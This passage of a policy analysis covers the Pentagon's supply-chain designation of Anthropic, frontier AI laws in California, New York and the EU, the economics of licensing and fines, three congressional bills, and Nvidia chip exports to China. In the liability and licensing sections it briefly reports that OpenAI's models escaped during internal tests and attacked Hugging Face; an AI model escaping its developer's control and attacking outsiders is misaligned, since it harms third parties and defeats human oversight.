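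The measure before the D.C. Circuit was also narrower, because it removed Claude only from the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713. Lin also had to consider an order to every federal agency and a ban on private business unrelated to military work. Measures that broad are harder to explain as protection for military computers, so they made retaliation more plausible.

But the judges also disagreed about what the same facts showed. Lin attributed some of Claude's refusals to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and nobody tried to stop the operation. The majority in Washington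 saw both episodes as reasons to doubt that Claude would do what the Pentagon needed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests that failed. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the § 4713 designation remained in force.

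### The argument for military control

Defenders of the Pentagon start from the premise that elected officials, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president, but not Anthropic's directors. Amodei also accepted this premise.

They add that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its judgement above theirs. This argument is less convincing when the technology is new, because legislators who never imagined software that could follow millions of people at once did not decide to allow it. Even so, a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a new law. Anthropic's restriction protected Americans only from surveillance with Claude, and the Pentagon could have used another company's model.

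The next premise, that a supplier can veto operations by forbidding certain uses, depends on how easily the military can replace the product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic could deny him Claude but could not stop an operation. A supplier comes much closer to a veto once its model is built into systems that the military cannot change during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, has this case in mind when he argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief for the government.

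If these premises hold, the Pentagon should avoid relying on a model whose maker reserves a say over lawful operations, which it can do by buying a different model. To justify a designation, it also has to show that the supplier is still dangerous after the Pentagon stops buying from it.

### The argument for a right to refuse

The first argument for Anthropic is that, unless a law compels it to sell, a company may choose its terms and a buyer may reject them. A developer also knows its model's faults better than its customers do, and it has good reason to refuse a use that it expects to kill people by mistake. But that knowledge is a better reason to warn the Pentagon than to overrule it, since the armed forces already test and fly experimental aircraft that their makers know to be dangerous.

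Another part of the argument is that the government should not be able to ruin a company for refusing a contract term, because the right to refuse is worth little if using it destroys the business. Officials who could punish a refusal could also punish criticism, and the people who know most about AI's dangers would then keep quiet. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies made this point to Lin's court, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in Washington, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

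The Pentagon's best reply is that it acted to protect itself, because if it merely stopped buying Claude, its contractors could keep using the model in the systems they build for it. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to have ways of dealing with risky subcontractors. Her answer shows a weakness in the reasons the Pentagon gave at the time, but the problem with subcontractors is real.

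The ultimatum is harder for the Pentagon to explain. Its lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Signing on 27 February would not have removed that danger, yet Hegseth had made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed. The Pentagon could argue that a company willing to sign may be less likely to tamper with its product later, but a company planning sabotage would also have good reason to sign.

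### Declining to buy and barring a firm

The Pentagon had several options between accepting Anthropic's terms and blacklisting it, each with a different effect on the company, though much of the public argument was framed as a choice between those two.

| Measure | What it stops | Legal position after the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract in the ordinary way | The Pentagon's own purchases | Lawful |
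| § 4713 designation | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, with a rehearing request pending |
| § 3252 designation | Anthropic's supplies for national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Trump's order | Use by every federal agency | Unlawful for agencies to carry out, according to Lin |
| Hegseth's announcement | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | Unlawful, and the government concedes that no statute allowed it |

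Hegseth's announcement would have reached much further than a decision not to buy from Anthropic, which would have affected only the Pentagon's own spending. A cloud company that rents computers to Anthropic and sells storage to the army would have had to give up one of those customers. Amazon and Google, both large shareholders in Anthropic, sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

The § 4713 designation lies between these extremes. In practice it resembles a decision not to buy that also covers the Pentagon's contractors. The Pentagon could have sought much the same result through contract terms barring suppliers from using Claude in certain systems, without declaring an American company a danger to national security.

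### Effects on revenue, military capability and other suppliers

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, though the government did not rebut them. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

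Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, which prevented most of the forecast loss. The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as proof that the company had suffered little, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then protecting the company. The record share sale in November is better evidence of the effect of the surviving ban on Pentagon work, since it came two months after Anthropic lost in Washington. Investors evidently did not expect that ban to cripple the company.

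Contractors may avoid Claude more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company that does both military and civilian work, dropping Claude may be cheaper than proving that nobody used it on a project where it is prohibited.

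The effect on military capability is much harder to measure, because the Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of its work with and without Claude. The six-month phase-out suggests that it could not replace the model immediately. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products they sell to the government, which takes time and money away from improving them. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in April, so at least one military organisation wanted Anthropic's best model weeks after the order to remove the company's products.

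Other suppliers' terms moved closer to what the Pentagon wanted, but the designations only partly explain this. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language in January, and xAI accepted it before he designated anyone. A large customer can often get such a term by insisting, particularly when several competitors want the work.

The threat of designation can lead a supplier to accept a contract term it would otherwise refuse. A hypothetical company might expect refusal to earn it goodwill from customers and staff worth $500 million. If refusing costs it only a $100 million contract, it will refuse. But if refusing could also bring a designation that would cost it $2 billion, it will accept the term if it thinks the chance of a lasting designation is above 20%, because its expected loss from refusing is then more than $500 million. With one court on each side, a cautious board could easily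 put the chance higher than that.

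## Licensing, mandatory rules and liability

Unlike contracts and voluntary commitments, a law binds the developers it covers whether or not they agree to it. By December 2026, California and the European Union had frontier AI laws in force, and New York's was weeks from taking effect. Members of Congress had also proposed letting the federal government block dangerous models.

### Licences, standards, disclosure and liability

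Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. An American drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The rules for carmakers are looser. Their cars must meet federal safety standards, but the companies certify this themselves and can start selling without prior approval. A disclosure duty is looser still. A food company that must print the sugar content on the packet may use as much sugar as it likes. Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue the manufacturer even though no official examined the toaster.

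The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because an unreviewed drug stays off the market but an uninspected car goes on sale. Officials with the power to halt dangerous products can also keep an AI model off the market, but only if they notice the danger and act in time.

### The laws in California, New York and the EU

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model.

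| Law | Models covered | Maximum fine | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Presumed to cover those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

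Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach California's threshold and 12 days to reach the EU's.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The state's attorney general enforces the fines, according to TensorFeed. A company could comply with a weak plan if it described the plan honestly and followed it.

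New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office to oversee them. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Besides disclosure, the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign, but the law still applies to it.

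The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. By early December 2026, it had held that power for four months, and SB 53 had been in effect for 11 months. It is too early to tell whether regulators will impose the largest fines they can.

### How large a fine has to be

In the release example, releasing early gains the firm $2 billion at an expected cost of $1 billion, for an expected net gain of $1 billion. Suppose a law forbids early release and the firm must pay a fine F if caught. If the authorities catch it with probability q, the fine deters the firm only if qF is more than $1 billion.

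A $1 million fine will not deter the firm even if the authorities catch every offender, because it is only a thousandth of the firm's $1 billion advantage. A fine of 3% of turnover can deter a large company. If the firm's turnover is $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026, the fine is $1.5 billion, and the firm will wait if its chance of paying is above two in three. If its turnover is $10 billion, the fine is $300 million, which is too small to deter it even if it is certain to pay.

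SB 53's fines are still useful, because the law mostly requires documents and doesn't forbid early release. A firm that could save $300,000 by not writing a safety report should expect to lose money by skipping it if the chance of a $1 million fine were above 30%. The fine is large enough to get the report written but far too small to change a decision about a valuable model.

A firm pays damages only if a disaster happens. In the release example the chance of that is 1%, so even if the victims are certain to win in court, damages must be $100 billion to raise the firm's expected cost by $1 billion. If the victims have a one-in-four chance of winning, perhaps because they cannot prove which model the attacker used, damages must be $400 billion. Few companies could pay that, and bankruptcy limits what the victims can collect.

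Liability is better suited to smaller and more frequent accidents. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records and causes $40 million of damage, the customer can probably identify the developer, and the developer can pay. Officials also do not have to understand the model in advance, because the developer, which knows the most about its product, chooses the precautions and pays for the damage if it chooses badly.

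### Testing existing law against OpenAI and Anthropic

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case raises the question of whether a developer is liable for harm its model does to outsiders during internal testing, when nobody has bought or used the product.

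The emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring should help California show that the company could have foreseen trouble. It may be harder to show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. A court case can also take years, during which developers will release many new models without knowing what precautions the court expects.

The Federal Trade Commission is using another existing power, its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)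 that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

A deception case is easiest when a company has made a specific false claim, so the law gives careless companies a reason to promise little. An unfairness case doesn't require a false claim, but the commission must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of either kind, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company disobeys. The investigation may therefore do more to uncover what happened than to deter a release worth billions of dollars.

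### The case for licensing

Licensing lets the state decide whether a model can be released, while fines and lawsuits leave that decision to the firm. The argument for licensing has four premises: some models can cause severe harm, the harm cannot be undone after release, the state can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and firms will not withhold dangerous models on their own.

**Severe harm.** The evidence for this premise grew in 2026. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release, and in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Developers have some incentive to exaggerate their models' power, but the attack on Hugging Face was real. It is hard to write a law that covers only the dangerous models. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods let developers build equally capable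 models with less of it, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

**Harm that cannot be undone.** The release of an open-weight model cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June after the government restricted it, but that does not undo any attack users have already carried out with it. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped during tests, so a licence required only for public release would have come too late. A licensing law would have to cover internal use as well, which means inspecting a company's research before it has a product to sell.

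**The state's ability to judge.** Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models. Five are as dangerous as the one in the release example, and the rest are harmless. Its tests identify 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly fail 10% of the harmless ones, so on average it delays 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. Delaying a dangerous model saves society $8 billion, and delaying a harmless one costs $2 billion. The regulator saves $36 billion and wastes $19 billion, a net gain of $17 billion, even though about two-thirds of the models it delays are harmless. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, it saves $7.2 billion and wastes $19.8 billion. With tests of this quality, licensing is worth having only if more than about one model in 37 is dangerous. A regulator can improve its results by reviewing only the most capable models, since dangerous ones are likely to be more common among them.

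American officials may not be ready to run such tests on every frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. The institute also points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

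Firms sometimes withhold models they consider too dangerous without a law requiring it, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But both companies chose their own standard for what was too dangerous, and licensing is still useful if firms hold back unreliably. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations argued that the government must set binding standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). A licence also binds a firm's American rivals, so a company that wants to wait but fears losing the market to a competitor may be better off with licensing.

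### Delay, capture and the advantage to large firms

Even an accurate regulator takes time to review a model, and users lose the benefits of a good one while they wait. A deadline limits this loss, but lawmakers have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Allowing the model to go on sale means an overworked regulator approves it without having judged it, while keeping it off the market lets a slow regulator delay it indefinitely. A law could avoid both problems by allowing one short extension that officials have to justify to a court.

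Regulatory capture is a danger because a licensing agency would deal regularly with the same few companies and might recruit its experts from them. Hiring private evaluators solves the shortage of government staff but increases the risk of capture if developers choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that fails a client's model may lose future work from that client, even if its fee does not depend on the result. A public agency could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from fees collected from all developers, so that no developer could reward a lenient evaluator.

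Licensing also favours large firms, because the cost of an application does not shrink with the size of the company. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Legislators can exempt small firms, but a small firm can still build a dangerous model, so it is safer to exempt them from paperwork such as annual audits than from tests of the model itself. The cost of developing a frontier model already excludes most newcomers, so licensing would be a relatively small additional barrier, but it could matter to a company that has found a much cheaper way to train one.

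### Licensing without a law

The Trump administration may already be licensing models informally. Its June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's later actions amounted to licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

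Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so it was not what OpenAI had planned. The restrictions on Anthropic were only two weeks old, which gave OpenAI good reason to take a request seriously. But a company may also agree to a short delay to keep good relations with officials, so this sequence doesn't prove that OpenAI feared punishment.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is to secrecy. Without public criteria, a president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political content in return for approval. The think tank imagines officials treating the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election,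 while denying it to the Democrats, though it reports no such case. An ordinary licensing law would make favouritism harder, because the criteria would be public and a rejected company could go to court. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to override a restriction.

### Three bills in Congress

No federal law sets safety rules for frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration focused on removing obstacles to American AI while the states continued to legislate. By early December 2026, however, Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

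| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standard | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
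| Power to block | Government can stop a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can stop an unacceptably dangerous model |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress should require them at every company. He announced the bill on 3 December in a statement carried by the Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. That would give the practice a legal basis, but how well it protected companies against favouritism would depend on the bill's rules on giving reasons for decisions and hearing appeals.

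The FRONTIER Act relies more on private evaluators. Under the July 2026 version, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish a report on it. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety plan and be audited yearly. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would have had to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to assess them continuously. These tiers answer only part of the objection about small firms, because the emergency power would still have covered every developer above the computing threshold.

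The evaluators were to judge whether, given a company's precautions, a model's expected benefits exceeded its catastrophic risk. The model in the release example fails because its expected harm of $10 billion is greater than its $2 billion of benefits. But the evaluator had to refer a model to the commerce secretary only if the risk was imminent, and a 1% chance of disaster might not count as imminent. In that case, the firm could release the model even though it had failed the assessment.

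If the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on fresh evidence. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting the full 90 days could therefore cost $900 million, slightly less than the $1 billion at stake in the release example, and a renewed order would raise the total. A wilful violation would also be a crime, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than the fine.

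*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points to a weakness in the July text, which created the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in one line of its definitions. The bill gave that official 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, set up the licensing of evaluators and define which model changes were large enough to need a new assessment. The official could also raise the computing threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

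Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the strongest role. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so the law could cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which a check at public release would miss. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If victims did not also have to prove carelessness, a company in Hugging Face's position could win much more easily than under an ordinary negligence claim. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grew in capability and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, something the other two bills do not directly address.

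The sponsors published an outline in November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented it as a minimum that states could exceed. The discussion draft that followed would give the commerce secretary the emergency power almost at once but delay most of the other measures for 18 months. That delay is a serious problem because developers could release several generations of models in that time. Some delay is unavoidable, since the government would have to recruit evaluators who could work inside the leading labs.

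Federal proposals moved away from overriding state laws during 2026. According to TensorFeed, an early draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have replaced state duties such as SB 53's with weaker ones for three years. Obernolte's July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also have barred states from imposing new frontier safety duties of the kinds it covered. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block models. None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws. However, Obernolte no longer formally supports Trahan's revised bill, and of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse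 and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to block models. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess companies and their models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would also override some state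 AI laws.

A company spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals that Anthropic had promoted since June. Safety advocates attacked it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release even harder to stop. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

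The July FRONTIER Act used the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. It too would have made its emergency order the only way the federal government could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so Hashim's worry about losing existing powers applies partly to the bill he prefers. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, it did not have to show publicly that the model threatened harm on that scale. A stricter test would have protected Anthropic from a mistaken or vindictive order, and the company had recently faced both risks.

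Requiring imminent danger makes sense for an emergency order, which can shut down a business before a court has heard its side, but it is a poor test for an ordinary release. In the release example, the chance of disaster is 1% and the expected harm is five times the benefit, but an official would struggle to call the disaster imminent, so the firm could probably release the model under Anthropic's draft.

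## Export controls and sales to rival states

An export control legally limits the sale or transfer of a technology to foreign buyers. Like model licensing, it requires the seller to ask permission, but the government's decision depends mainly on who the buyer is. For example, the US government has no objection to Nvidia selling a chip to a data centre in Ohio, but it may forbid the sale of the same chip to one in Shanghai, because the buyer could use it to train models for the Chinese armed forces.

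Chip sales to China are a clear case of a firm profiting while others bear the risk. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had let him do it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

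### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules for chips. It grades them mainly by "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the bureau's threshold to China. For the most powerful chips, the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse.

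In January 2026 the bureau moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the upper limit at a performance score of 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. It must also certify that it will send China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

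A Chinese developer can get round these checks by buying through a foreign subsidiary, paying a middleman to smuggle chips, or renting computing power in another country. The bureau has required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. It repeated this requirement in guidance issued in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026).

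Renting is harder to stop because the chips never enter China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires sellers to get a licence before supplying chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule still depends on what the seller knows, so a Chinese customer hidden behind a shell company could escape it.

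### Nvidia's sales to China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022. They applied to chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the resulting A800 and H800. A year later, the bureau closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 on the rule's measure of processing performance.

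The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. The deal raised little money because Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip. The H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, so the government's 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

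In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, in return for a 25% cut of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration turned to an import tariff. It had the chips, which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China so that it could charge a 25% tariff when they entered the country, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. The January rule provided a reason for the detour by requiring that the chips be tested in an American laboratory.

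Beijing then held the sales back. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, began in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

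Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company no longer ships them and expects no further revenue from them. Nvidia announced the halt days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026) reported that Nvidia's compliance staff now report directly to a new board committee on national security and export controls. The board also said it did not intend to reinstate Huang, but he was chief executive again before the end of the month.

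### Lobbying and the bills in Congress

Nvidia has fought hard for looser rules. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. If Banks's figure is right, Nvidia spent about 0.2% of its China sales in a single later quarter.

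The scandal over Jensen Huang weakened Nvidia's position. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the 2026 defence bill included three export control measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar limits. It would hurt the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

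Faisal reports that Nvidia will require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits.

### The case for selling

Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He and other supporters of sales argue mainly that they keep China dependent on Nvidia's chips. Developers who train models on these chips write their software for them, and rewriting it for another company's chips is slow and expensive. Nvidia's sales also take customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which need revenue and experience to improve.

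Beijing's conduct is good evidence for this premise. According to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If Beijing saw no danger in dependence, it would have less reason to turn away superior hardware. But this also makes dependence a poor goal for American policy. Even if Washington allows sales, Beijing can limit imports to just enough chips to help its developers while its own industry catches up.

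The argument also relies on the premise that Chinese revenue pays for American research. That was more convincing when Nvidia was smaller. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, so the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China was about 2% of the total. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. Nvidia would not have to cancel research projects if it lost the China sales.

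The indirect trade is much larger. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10% to 14% at the latest quarter's pace. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. If she is right, other customers will buy the capacity that China would have used, and the ban will cost the United States little.

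The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, and Nvidia has begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, so supporters of the H200 sales can argue that China is getting old technology. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity and equipment. Quantity matters as much as age, so the January rule limited both.

### The case for refusing

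Opponents of the sales assume that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. These developers have engineers, data and electricity, but Chinese factories cannot yet match the chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan. Smuggling supports this assumption, since companies would not pay a middleman's markup and risk prosecution for something they could easily buy at home. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

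Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer, says some of that training may have taken place in data centres outside China. Critics attribute as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to direct and indirect Chinese demand. That would be about $23 billion in the latest quarter, almost ten times the licensed sales. This is an upper estimate from people who want tighter controls, but even if the true figure were half as large, the dispute over H200 licences would concern only a small part of the trade.

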